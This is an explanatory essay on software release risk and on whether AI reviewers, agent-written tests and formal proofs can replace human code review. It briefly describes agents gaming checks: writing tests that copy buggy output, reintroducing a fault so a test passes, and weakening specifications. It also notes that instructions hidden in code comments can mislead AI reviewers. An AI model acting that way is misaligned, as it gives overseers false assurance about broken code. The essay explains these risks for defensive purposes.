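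Rolling back a release doesn't repair the data it corrupted. Suppose an online shop's release includes a script that shortens every saved delivery address to 40 characters. A canary release doesn't limit the damage, because the script runs once on the database that the old and new versions share. Restoring last night's backup would recover the addresses but erase today's orders. If the shop keeps backups for 30 days and discovers the problem after 40 days, every backup contains the shortened addresses.

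A privacy leak can make a canary look healthier than the old version. To speed up its order page, the shop might save each page and reuse it for the next request to the same web address. If the web address doesn't identify the customer, the next visitor sees another customer's name, purchases and home address. The server records this as a fast, successful request. A small canary limits how many customers are affected, but the team can't take back what strangers have already seen.

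Attacks on a vulnerability can also look like ordinary traffic. Suppose the order page shows any order whose number appears in the web address, without checking that it belongs to the visitor. An attacker who requests ten orders a second can copy a million of them in 28 hours. On a site with 100,000 requests a minute, those requests add 0.6% to the traffic, and all of them succeed.

Organisations often miss intrusions. SecurityWeek reports 2025 figures from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Victims detected the breach themselves in 52% of cases and learned of it from an outside organisation in 34%. The median attacker had been inside for 14 days before anyone noticed, compared with 11 days in 2024 and 146 in 2015. These figures exclude intrusions that nobody has discovered.

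Rare faults do produce signals, but sometimes not until long after release. For example, a program might set a voucher to expire in a year by taking today's date and adding one to the year. On 29 February this produces a date that doesn't exist, and in Python the program stops with an error. A canary release on any other day wouldn't reveal the fault, so if it were released in December 2026, it would stay hidden until 2028. Microsoft's gateway defect similarly stayed hidden for more than three months. A test that sets the date to 29 February would find the voucher fault in a fraction of a second.

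### Comparing the harm

The three tests fit into one estimate of the harm that a defect can be expected to do:

**expected harm = chance of escape × (exposure per hour × hours until containment × harm per exposure + harm that cannot be undone)**

Pre-release checks reduce the chance that a defect reaches production. Once it is there, canaries and feature flags reduce exposure to it per hour, and alerts and rollbacks shorten the time until it is contained. Production monitoring cannot reduce damage that has already happened.

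In a service that handles 100,000 requests a minute, a visible fault that the team stops after ten minutes in a canary release with 1% of traffic affects 10,000 requests. A silent fault that runs on all traffic for 90 days affects about 13 billion, or 1.3 million times as many.

The defect would not affect most of those 13 billion requests. If one request in 100,000 involves two discount codes, the shop gives one wrong discount a minute. At £4 each, these discounts cost the shop £518,400 over 90 days. The next table compares this with a crash that makes all 10,000 canary requests fail, at 5p each, and with a leaked customer list that costs £2 million. The costs are invented, and each defect has a 10% chance of escaping.

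| Defect | Harm if it escapes | Expected harm | Expected harm if containment takes half as long | Expected harm if escape is half as likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash in a canary | £500 | £50 | £25 | £25 |
| Wrong discount | £518,400 | £51,840 | £25,920 | £25,920 |
| Leaked customer list | £2,000,000 | £200,000 | £200,000 | £100,000 |

Better monitoring is a very good investment for catching the wrong discount. A nightly check that caught the error within a day would cut the loss by almost 99%, to £5,760. To reduce losses as much before release, the shop's tests and reviewers would have to catch about 99% of the similar faults they now miss.

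Faster containment doesn't reduce the loss in the third row, because the example assumes that an attacker already has the list. In practice, the longer a security hole stays open, the more likely somebody is to find it, so quick patching still reduces the expected loss. Averages understate the case for prevention. A 1% chance of losing £50 million has the same expected cost as a certain loss of £500,000, but only the larger loss would put a small company out of business.

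### Monitoring code that agents wrote

AI-written code may also make monitoring less effective, and there is some direct evidence about logs. In *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?*, Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues (2026) compared 4,550 agent pull requests with 3,276 human ones from popular repositories in the AIDev dataset. In 58.4% of the repositories, agents added, changed or removed log statements in a smaller share of their pull requests than people did. In a typical project, they did so about 16% less often.

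Agents and people logged errors in much the same way and differed mostly in how they recorded normal operation. People logged more inside loops in 32.5% of repositories, and a manual check suggested that they more often recorded that an operation had completed. Those records matter most for silent defects, which leave no error log. To trace thousands of wrong discounts, for example, an engineer needs details of orders that seemed to go well.

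The gap is modest, and part of it may come from the tasks developers give agents. In pull requests of more than 2,500 lines, agents and people had almost the same number of log changes per 1,000 lines. People's logs are also incomplete. Ouatiti and colleagues cite earlier research on distributed systems in which many failures left no log entry.

Telling agents to write logs did not reliably work. The paper reports that agents failed to follow 67% of logging requests, but this figure seems to come from only 15 pull requests with instructions in the task description. Standing instructions in a project file worked even less often. Only 3 of 36 pull requests added the logs those instructions called for, although some agents may never have received the file. People made 72.5% of the later repairs to agents' logging, mostly without mentioning the problem in a review. AIDev's agents date from 2025,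 so current ones may do better.

The more serious worry is that an agent will build its own misunderstanding of a task into the alerts. This remains conjecture, because the logging study didn't examine it.

The effect of many simultaneous changes is also mostly conjecture, although arithmetic helps to narrow it down. If the shop makes 20 releases a day and a fault surfaces after two days, engineers have 40 releases to suspect. At eight times the pace, they have 320. The longer list matters less if they can reproduce the fault, because they can test the version in the middle, rule out half the releases, and repeat. This takes at most six tests for 40 releases and nine for 320.

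The search becomes impractical if the fault appears only under full load, because each test is then another experiment on customers. It also gets harder if the fault appears only when two changes are combined. Twenty releases form 190 possible pairs, while 160 form 12,720. Few of those pairs will touch the same part of the system, so the number of real candidates grows more slowly, but nobody on call knows in advance which pairs to ignore. Old releases are also harder to roll back, because later changes may depend on them.

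On-call engineers may also have to fix code that nobody has read closely. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* reports that most teams in New Relic's survey often release AI-written code without checking it line by line. The survey doesn't show whether this affects repair times. Engineers have always had to repair code that colleagues wrote, and an agent can now explain an unfamiliar function in seconds. But it may not be able to explain why the business wanted the function to work that way, which the engineer needs to know when a discount looks wrong.

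### How quickly attackers and defenders act

Containing a known vulnerability usually means installing a patch. Several organisations measure how long patching takes and how soon attackers strike. On attack timing, Garrity's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (2026) uses data from VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited vulnerabilities. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) gives Mandiant's estimate, and Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* adds the figures for earlier years. On patching time, Poireault's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (2026) covers a report by the credit-rating company Moody's, and CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* covers Verizon's annual study of data breaches.

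| Measure | Reported by | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time from publication to first known exploitation | Garrity | 120 days in 2025 | 80 days in the first half of 2026 |
| Average time from patch to exploitation | Help Net Security | −1 day in 2024 | −7 days in 2025 (estimate) |
| Median time to patch vulnerabilities with known exploitation | Poireault | Not given | 87 days |
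| Median time to patch other vulnerabilities | Poireault | Not given | 107 days |
| Median time until fully patched | CyberScoop | 32 days a year earlier | 43 days in the year to October 2025 |

A negative number means attacks began before a patch existed. Mandiant and VulnCheck count from different events, so their figures of −7 days and 80 days are compatible. A few vulnerabilities that attackers used secretly for months can also pull an average below zero while the median stays positive. In VulnCheck's data, attackers had exploited 23.4% of the vulnerabilities on or before the day of publication, down from 28.9% in 2025, and even immediate patching would have been too late for those.

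Both measures cover only vulnerabilities that somebody exploited, which are a small minority. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports Google's finding that attackers had exploited 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026. Garrity's figure is higher, at 1.4%, partly because it also counts older vulnerabilities that attackers had only just begun to exploit. A team can therefore safely postpone most patches if it can tell which ones can wait.

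The patching figures are older than they look. Moody's used February 2026 data on vulnerabilities from the previous two years, and Verizon's data end in October 2025, before the surge in AI-assisted vulnerability research, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR*. The two medians also come from different samples and may be measured from different starting points, so the gap between 43 and 87 days doesn't show that patching slowed.

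Verizon's study suggests that organisations were already near the limit of how many vulnerabilities they could fix. They fully fixed 26% of the vulnerabilities in the US government's catalogue of exploited ones, down from 38% a year earlier. But the median organisation had 16 of them to patch, up from 11. Since 38% of 11 and 26% of 16 are both about four, a typical organisation may have fixed as many as before while its backlog grew.

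### The effect of AI-found vulnerabilities

AI has since added to that backlog. According to Markovic, monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. CyberScoop (2026) reports that Microsoft's July security update fixed 622 vulnerabilities, three times the previous record of 206 in June.

AI tends to find serious vulnerabilities. Google found that half of those AI had probably discovered would let an attacker run code remotely on the victim's machine, compared with 26% of the others. Google's researchers attribute this largely to research programmes directing AI agents at critical systems. So far, attackers have not favoured these vulnerabilities. Garrity found confirmed exploitation of 14 out of 1,061 (1.3%), about the same rate as for vulnerabilities in general.

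The number of exploited vulnerabilities is rising, but estimates of the pace differ. VulnCheck counted 10% more in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, while the number of vulnerabilities published rose by 45%. Google counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities from January to August, against 127 in all of 2025, which is a 67% higher monthly rate. Google's count is smaller and covers two more months of 2026. VulnCheck's data may also show a smaller rise because exploitation is often discovered long after a vulnerability is published.

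Publishing a patch can help attackers, because they can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the vulnerability. Google's researchers think AI may be making this easier. In one case, an AI agent from Hacktron found a vulnerability in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more were within a week.

Keeping a vulnerability secret until it is patched offers less protection than it used to. Anthropic describes the usual convention as disclosing a vulnerability 90 days after its discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose AI agents found an undisclosed vulnerability from only a rough idea of it. Ezra and Zhang (2026), in *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*, report that attacks on two leaked PHP vulnerabilities reached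 Amazon's decoy servers four days before disclosure and 12 hours before the fix. Their article appeared in a venture capital firm's newsletter, but they cite Amazon's own account.

Maintainers also need time to write the patches. Anthropic's Project Glasswing uses its Claude models to search widely used software for vulnerabilities. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to 281 open-source projects and knew of patches for 97, according to company figures quoted in a post on the security site Openwall (2026). Many of the reports must have been recent, so the 6% patch rate isn't evidence that maintainers ignored them. *Project Glasswing Update* (2026) says that several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down, and that serious bugs took about two weeks each to patch. VulnCheck later found that under 10% of Anthropic's findings had reached maintainers, so most were still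 to come.

In June, CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, directed federal agencies to fix high-risk vulnerabilities quickly and postpone the rest. The worst vulnerabilities are on publicly exposed systems, and attackers already exploit them, can automate the attack and can take full control of the system. ExecutiveGov reports that agencies must fix these within three days and investigate whether anyone has already broken in, because a patch does not remove an intruder. Agencies have 180 days, until early December 2026, to meet the deadlines.

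### Software that a team cannot quickly roll back

A company that runs its own servers can repair them all itself. Markovic notes that cloud providers often fix AI-found vulnerabilities in production without publishing a record of them. A company that sells routers, phones or medical pumps has to publish an update and wait for customers to install it. How long containment takes depends on the slowest customers, and some devices never get the update.

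Even withdrawing a faulty update immediately may not help. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update for its Windows software and withdrew it after 78 minutes. By then about 8.5 million computers had crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. Crashes are the easiest kind of defect to notice, but the update had gone to customers everywhere at once, and many computers could not start up properly to receive the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand.

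Device makers also receive less data about what goes wrong, and none from devices that are offline. Google Cloud says that routers and VPN devices, which connect remote staff to a company's network, typically lack the standard monitoring tools that would detect an intruder.

Production monitoring can miss a fault that takes months to appear. In 2015, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warned that a Boeing 787 could lose all its alternating-current power after 248 days of continuous operation, because a counter in the generator software would overflow. The period is consistent with a counter that increments every hundredth of a second and overflows at 2³¹. Even a six-month canary release would have ended before the overflow. Boeing found the fault in a laboratory, and the FAA ordered operators to switch the aircraft's power off periodically.

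### Legal limits on releasing first

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act makes part of production monitoring a legal duty. It applies to hardware and software products that connect to another device or a network, as McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act* explains. It doesn't cover an ordinary website, but it could cover the online shop's phone app.

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, and any severe security incident. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, an early warning is due within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours. The final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available for a vulnerability, and within a month for an incident. A supplementary act from December 2025 allows the national team that receives a report to delay passing it on in exceptional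 cases.

The first two deadlines start when the manufacturer becomes aware of the problem, so they speed up the response only after an attack has been noticed.

Most of the Act's other duties apply from 11 December 2027. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) summarises them as designing products to be secure and handling vulnerabilities throughout a product's operational life. The Act also bars manufacturers from selling a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities, even if they plan to fix them in a later update. It excludes medical devices, cars and certified aviation products, which have their own rules.

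In the United States, the makers of many medical devices need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration before first selling them. They need it again before a software change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, although changes that only improve security usually don't require it. Since December 2022, the law has also let manufacturers get a specified set of future changes approved in advance. Since March 2023, makers of connected devices have had to submit a plan for monitoring and fixing vulnerabilities after sale. This plan doesn't replace the evidence they must provide before sale.

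Aviation has the strictest limits on failure. The FAA's rule on large aircraft's systems, which it revised in 2024, requires any catastrophic failure to be extremely improbable. The FAA interprets this in its guidance as about one in a billion per flight hour. Airlines would need about three billion flight hours without such a failure to establish this rate from experience with 95% confidence. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each flew 3,000 hours a year would take 1,000 years to fly that many hours.

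Manufacturers therefore have to show that the software is safe before the aircraft carries passengers, usually by following a standard called DO-178C. For the most critical software, their tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If the program allows reverse thrust only when the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled the lever, one pair of tests must differ only in whether the wheels are on the ground, and another only in whether the lever is pulled.

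## Can automated checks before release replace human code review?

Teams have to prevent permanent harm, such as leaks and corrupted data, before release. Most still rely on a colleague to read each change. Some engineers want AI reviewers, automated tests and mathematical proof to do that job instead. These checks can already replace human reading for many low-risk changes. For the rest, AI reviewers and people each find bugs that the other misses.

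### The argument for ending mandatory review

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026), a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, argues that coding agents have made mandatory human review unnecessary. He says agents can serve all four purposes of review at lower cost, which are finding defects, enforcing standards, passing on knowledge and keeping the team aware of changes. An agent can read the whole file, its tests and its history, while a person usually reads only the changed lines. It can also rewrite code to match the team's style and explain each change to colleagues.

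He then argues that having people approve agents' code is a dead end. Agents write long, plausible code with subtle errors, and a tired reviewer approves it because it looks right and the tests pass. The review queue also grows as fast as the agents' output. Developers at large organisations already spend 10–15% of their working hours on review, and the benefit of human review shrinks as AI reviewers improve.

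His proposal is milder than his title suggests. An independent agent would review most changes, but people would still approve high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code for which a named person is legally responsible.

The claim about careless approval is the weakest part of the argument. At the firms Chen and Stratton studied, reviewers took longer and commented more after the firms began using agents. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that in open-source projects, the share of agents' merged pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, the same share as for pull requests written by people. However, for 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only human reviewer was the developer who had given the agent the task. That developer may share the agent's misunderstanding of the task.

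### What human reviewers find

Monperrus supports his case with two older studies of Microsoft. Bacchelli and Bird, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, sorted 570 review comments and found that only 14% concerned defects, mostly small logic errors, while 29% suggested code improvements, such as making it more readable. Yet 44% of the programmers they surveyed gave finding defects as their main reason for reviewing. Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford (2015), in *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*, similarly reported that about 15% of comments pointed to a possible defect and at least half concerned maintainability.

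The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* points out that these percentages don't show how many defects reviewers miss. If three of a reviewer's 20 comments are about defects, the figure is 15% whether the change contained three defects or 30. The reviewer found all of them in the first case and a tenth in the second.

Reviewers do better when they know the code. Czerwonka and colleagues found that programmers considered 33% of comments on their code useful when the reviewer was new to that part of it, but about 67% by the reviewer's third review of it. In Bacchelli and Bird's survey, developers said that reviewers who knew a file found subtler defects. If agents take over the routine reviews, people will get less practice with the code and may do worse on the difficult reviews.

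### How many bugs AI reviewers find

Monperrus's main evidence that agents are capable enough is that the best ones now solve more than 80% of SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python projects. But an agent in that test starts with a report describing the bug, while a reviewer has to notice the bug without knowing whether there is one.

In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) turned some SWE-bench problems into a test of code review. They traced each bug to the pull request that introduced it and asked AI reviewers to examine that pull request. The best systems found only about a third of 174 known bugs, and Google's Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%. Being able to fix a bug clearly doesn't guarantee being able to find it, although the score isn't directly comparable with a repair rate and the strongest model tested, GPT-5.2, is now old.

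Newer models with access to the whole project do much better. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 bugs from 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before merging, and developers had fixed the other half later. The AI reviewers could search the project but weren't told that it contained a bug. A bug counted as found if it was among the reviewer's five most serious findings.

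Claude Opus 5 found 71.9% of the bugs, and each review took an average of 9.8 minutes and cost an average of $2.97. Claude Opus 4.6, the February model, had found 47.7%. Opus 5 found 64.2% of the bugs that people had missed. If it found the same share of the four defects that escape from the online shop each week, between one and two would remain.

| Reviewer | Known bugs found | Known bugs missed |
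|---|---|---|
| People | 50% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 71.9% | 28.1% |
| Both | 82.1% | 17.9% |

Yang and colleagues chose equal numbers of bugs that reviewers had caught and missed, so the figure for people doesn't measure their skill. The benchmark also leaves out bugs that nobody has found yet. Taken at face value, the table suggests that a team with both kinds of reviewer would miss 57% more bugs if it removed the people.

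The combined figure assumes that people would find as many problems working with an AI reviewer as they did without one, which may be optimistic. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which AI help increased the number of minor problems reviewers found but not the number of serious ones.

In Yang and colleagues' data, people were better at finding maintainability problems, and AI reviewers were better at finding severe bugs and reliability problems. The AI reviewers did worse on long changes and on bugs that weren't visible in the changed lines. Their scores were up to 25.5% lower on 800 further tasks from two large company codebases, partly because only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects.

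AI reviewers opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs but correctly identified the bug in only 56.2%. They seldom ran the code. In one task from Selenium, a browser-testing tool, a code comment and the pull request text both described what a condition was supposed to do. Every model approved the condition because of these descriptions, without detecting that it did something else.

### Whether several AI reviewers are better than one

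An agent often writes the description as well as the code, so its misunderstanding can also mislead an AI reviewer. The agent and reviewer may also miss the same flaws because of their training, though the agents that Sun and colleagues tested found most of their own flaws when asked to look. Monperrus acknowledges the risk and proposes that several independent reviewers, perhaps using different models, must all approve a change. He also wants AI reviewers to flag uncertainty and specialised models to check security.

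Extra reviewers help less than one might expect. On the bugs that people had found only after merging, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each missed slightly more than half. If their misses were independent, the chance that all three would miss a bug would be:

**0.534 × 0.522 × 0.510 ≈ 14%**

When Yang and colleagues combined reviews from these three models, the combined review still missed 47% of the bugs. The agent that merged the reviews may have thrown out some correct findings, but most of the missed bugs were probably hard for every model. Asking GPT-5.6 Sol for a more comprehensive review worked slightly better, missing 46% at about a quarter of the cost.

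Song (2026) found more benefit from mixing models in *When Does a Second Model Help?*. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work by Claude, ten of them code. Two separate reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by another company's model found 56.7%. Two reviews by the best outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from a better reviewer rather than variety. Song also cites Kim and colleagues, who found that when two models were both wrong on one set of tests, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

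Requiring every reviewer to agree also increases false alarms. If three reviewers each independently object to 10% of sound changes, together they will hold up 27%.

Adding more AI reviewers offers limited protection against an attacker who hides instructions to them in a code comment, because they all read the same comment. Monperrus concedes that nobody has fully solved this problem, which human reviewers don't have.

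### False alarms, ignored comments and past incidents

False alarms matter when judging a reviewer, because one that flagged everything would find every bug and still be useless. Claude Opus 5 listed about six findings per change, but Yang and colleagues did not measure how many were false alarms. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that AI models often find fault with correct code, and that more detailed instructions can make this worse.

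A review tool can also write useful comments and still miss most bugs. Pereira and colleagues' AI judges rated 78% of Gemini Code Assist's comments as useful, although it found few of the known bugs. A team that judged the tool only by developers' reactions could easily mistake it for a strong safeguard.

Developers' responses to AI comments vary widely. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) found that developers acted on 0.9% to 19.2% of comments from early AI review tools, depending on the tool, compared with 60% of human comments. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) studied 54,713 comments and found that developers had marked 72.9% of Copilot's as resolved, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's.

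The newer tools may well be better, but these figures measure different things. The first study checked whether the code changed, while the second counted clicks on a "resolved" button. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) points out that closing a discussion doesn't show that anybody fixed the problem. An unresolved comment may also have been correct. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of unresolved comments and found that developers had accepted the advice in 114 of them. In 67 the AI's comment was incorrect, and in 112 the developer had written the code that way on purpose.

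Tests on past incidents come closer to measuring prevented harm. OpenAI's *Datadog uses Codex for system-level code review* (2026) describes how Datadog, an observability company, gave Codex old pull requests that had passed human review but contributed to incidents. The engineers responsible said Codex's comments would have made a difference in about 22% of cases, so it found risks that people had missed. In a similar test by Anthropic, the share was about a third.

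Both companies sell the AI reviewers that were tested. Engineers who know how an incident happened will also recognise a relevant warning more easily than they would have at the time. Neither test shows how many harmless changes the AI would also have flagged, or how many incidents human reviewers had prevented.

### What practitioners expect

Agarwal and colleagues studied practitioners' writing because GitHub statistics supported opposite conclusions depending on small choices in the analysis. They collected 38,709 blog articles and Reddit threads, used an AI model to label a sample of 3,100, and built a theory of how AI changes code review.

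Practitioners disagree about whether automated review improves quality. Some say it finds injection attacks and faults that span several files, while others say it comments on style and misses tasks that interfere with each other under heavy load. They agree more about the long-term harm of reading less code. Many describe "comprehension debt", the gap between the code a team runs and the code it understands. Shallow reviews widen this gap, which makes later reviews harder and can make them shallower too.

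The theory describes what people believe, and Agarwal and colleagues have not tested it. People who write about AI online are also more likely than others to be enthusiasts, critics or vendors. But the worry is consistent with the Microsoft finding that reviewers improve with exposure to the code.

Osmani (2026), in *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works*, wants developers to do more of the work before a reviewer sees the change. For each pull request, they should state its purpose in a sentence or two, include evidence that it works (such as test results, logs or a screenshot), give its level of risk, identify the parts AI wrote, and point out one or two places that need human attention.

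This would save reviewers time, but an agent can write a persuasive description as easily as it writes code. Evidence is more valuable if a reviewer can rerun it. Osmani also advises developers never to submit code they can't explain, and an agent's test results can't guarantee that the developer can explain the code.

### Tests that agree with the bug

Agents can write hundreds of tests in minutes, including tests for awkward cases that a busy developer might skip. The difficult part of writing a test is deciding the expected answer, which testers call the oracle. If an agent works out that answer from the code, the test can pass even when the code is wrong.

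The online shop's faulty discount code adds two 20% codes together and charges £60 for a £100 order, instead of £64. Here are two tests an agent might write for it:

```python
# Expected answer copied from the code's own output
assert total(price=100, codes=[20, 20]) == 60

# Expected answer worked out from the shop's rule
assert total(price=100, codes=[20, 20]) == 64
```

The first test passes and the second exposes the fault. The first is worse than no test, because it will fail when somebody corrects the code, and an agent might then bring the fault back to make the test pass.

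The usual measures of test quality don't reveal this. Osmani mentions requiring tests to run at least 70% of the code, but the bad test may run every line of the function. Mutation testing, a stricter measure, uses a tool that makes small deliberate changes to the code, such as replacing a plus with a minus, and counts how many the tests detect. The bad test would detect most such changes and score well. It would even fail if a change made the code correct.

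Teams can reduce the risk by having one agent write tests from the requirements without seeing the code that another agent writes. Both agents may still misread an ambiguous request in the same way, so a person should check the expected answers for important rules. For a pricing rule, checking a dozen expected prices takes much less time than reading the code that calculates them.

Tests based on a program's existing behaviour are useful when a change isn't supposed to alter that behaviour. If an agent reorganises the code that calculates discounts, comparing the new prices with those recorded from the old version will show whether any have changed, but prices that were already wrong will still pass.

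### What a proof guarantees

Formal verification replaces examples with a proof that covers every input. A programmer writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do, in a language such as Dafny or Lean. A person or an AI then writes the program and a proof that it meets the specification, and a computer checks the proof. In Dafny, the tool finds many of the steps by itself. For the shop's discounts, a first specification might be:

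```text
For every price of at least 0, and all codes a and b from 0 to 100:
    0 ≤ total(price, a, b) ≤ price
```

With prices in whole pence up to £1,000, there are about a billion combinations of price and two codes. A test tries one combination, while a proof covers all of them. Two 60% discounts would add up to 120% and make the total negative, so the faulty code can't satisfy this specification. The proof would fail, and the shop would never owe a customer money on an order.

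Suppose the agent then makes the code stop at zero. The proof now succeeds, but two 20% codes still reduce £100 to £60. The specification is true but incomplete. Even a program that gave every order away would satisfy it. A better version states the rule itself:

**total = price × (100 − a) × (100 − b) ÷ 10,000, rounded down to a whole penny**

This rules out the £60 answer. But it omits the shop's ban on using two codes on sale items, so a fully verified program could break that ban. It also doesn't limit how long the calculation takes or who may see the order. If the rule itself is wrong, a program proved to follow it will be wrong too.

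A proof also depends on assumptions about everything around the program. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) found 16 bugs in three verified systems. Most arose where the verified code interacted with unverified code, such as the operating system, that didn't behave as the proof assumed. The study found no errors in the verified protocols themselves, a far better record than testing usually achieves.

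Formal verification has remained rare because it takes so much work. The proof for seL4, an operating-system core of under 10,000 lines that researchers verified in 2009, took around 20 person-years. AI could greatly reduce the human work required, and it wouldn't need to be trustworthy if a reliable program checked every step of its proofs.

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave AI models more than 12,000 formal specifications and asked for programs proven to meet them. The models succeeded in 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verification tool for the Rust language) and 27% in Lean. The tasks differed between languages, so the gaps don't simply reflect how hard each language is. AI has since become much better at machine-checked proof, so current models would probably do better.

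But the models received ready-made specifications. Most business software has none, and an agent that drafts one can misread the request, just as it can when writing tests. People would then need to review the specification and check that the agent hadn't weakened it or added a convenient assumption. Reviewing the specification instead of the code is worthwhile when the specification is much shorter, as it often is for encryption, data formats and access rules. It helps less with a web page whose correct behaviour is mostly a matter of taste.

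### Teams that merge code with little human reading

Meta has the largest documented system for releasing changes without human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system, called RADAR, had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged over 331,000 of them. Some of these changes come from people, but many come from an internal agent that follows standard instructions for jobs such as removing unused code.

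Each of the agent's changes has to pass several checks:

1. **Track record.** Over the previous 60 days, changes made with the same instructions must have caused no production incidents and few reverts. A daily limit prevents any one set of instructions from flooding the system.
2. **Risk score.** A machine-learning model predicts how likely the change is to cause an incident. Instructions with a strong record qualify if the change is in the safer half of all changes, and others only if it is in the safest 20%. For changes that people write, the usual limit is the safest 5%.
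3. **AI review.** A language model reads the change and must place every part of it in a safe category, such as added tests or formatting, with a confidence of at least eight out of ten. Any sign of a bug, security flaw or major restructuring sends the change to a person.
4. **Automated validation.** The change must pass the usual automatic checks before it merges, and afterwards Meta still releases it in stages.

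Changes that went through RADAR had one-third the revert rate and one-fiftieth the incident rate of other changes. Meta chose these changes for their low risk, so the difference doesn't show that automated review is 50 times safer than human review. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the riskiest 10% of changes contain 60% of those that cause incidents. Even before any review, the incident rate in that tenth would be 13.5 times the rate in the rest.

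A fair test would send a random half of the eligible changes to human reviewers and compare the results. Even without such a test, the figures show that a company can merge hundreds of thousands of carefully selected changes with few incidents, using automated checks instead of human review. They don't support removing human review for the changes that RADAR rejects.

A Place for Mom, an American company that helps families find care for older relatives, has gone further in using agents to build new software. According to the AAIF, a Linux Foundation group for AI agents, agents have built the company's Grace platform from the first commit, and it has been in production since November 2025. The team merged 2,822 pull requests in ten months, about 13 every working day, after a ten-stage review by several agents.

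The AAIF doesn't report how much of this code people read or how many incidents followed, so the case shows only that such a pace is possible. Austin Brown, one of the company's engineers, warns of comprehension debt, where someone can now release in two hours what used to take two days but may not understand it well enough to fix it if it breaks at night.

### Sending changes to the right reviewer

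Monperrus, Osmani, and Yang and colleagues all want people to concentrate on the riskiest changes, despite disagreeing about the rest. The online shop could apply their advice like this:

| Change | Possible harm | Checks before merging | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a help page | Small and easy to undo | Existing tests | Automatic |
| Change the order of search results | Visible and easy to undo | Tests, code scanning and AI review | Automatic, unless the AI reviewer objects or is unsure |
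| Change how discounts combine | Silent losses that build up | The same, plus tests from the written rule | A person who knows the rule and reads the tests and main calculation |
| Change logins, payments or access to orders | Leaks or theft that nobody can undo | The same, plus a security review and perhaps a proof of the access rule | A person who knows the code and reads all of it |

Yang and colleagues found that AI reviewers miss more in long or mixed changes, which suggests moving those changes up a level. The shop should base the level on the files and data a change touches rather than on its author's description, since an agent that misunderstands its task will also misjudge the risk.

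Routing can greatly shorten review queues. The shop's overloaded reviewer can handle 10 pull requests a day but receives 10.9. If 40% no longer need human review, about 6.5 a day remain, and the average time to get through review falls to less than a third of a day. The real gain would be smaller, because the remaining changes are the ones that take longest to read. Practitioners studied by Agarwal and colleagues likewise said that delivery speeds up when rules reserve human approval for important changes and slows down when rules require it for every change.

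Before relying on the automatic route, the shop could run it in parallel with human review and record which changes it would have approved. At about 4.4 such changes a day, the shop would have 300 within 14 weeks. If reviewers found no serious defect in any of them, the shop could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such changes contain a serious defect its reviewers can detect. A rate just under 1% would still let through nearly one such defect a month, which the shop could accept for search results but not for payments.
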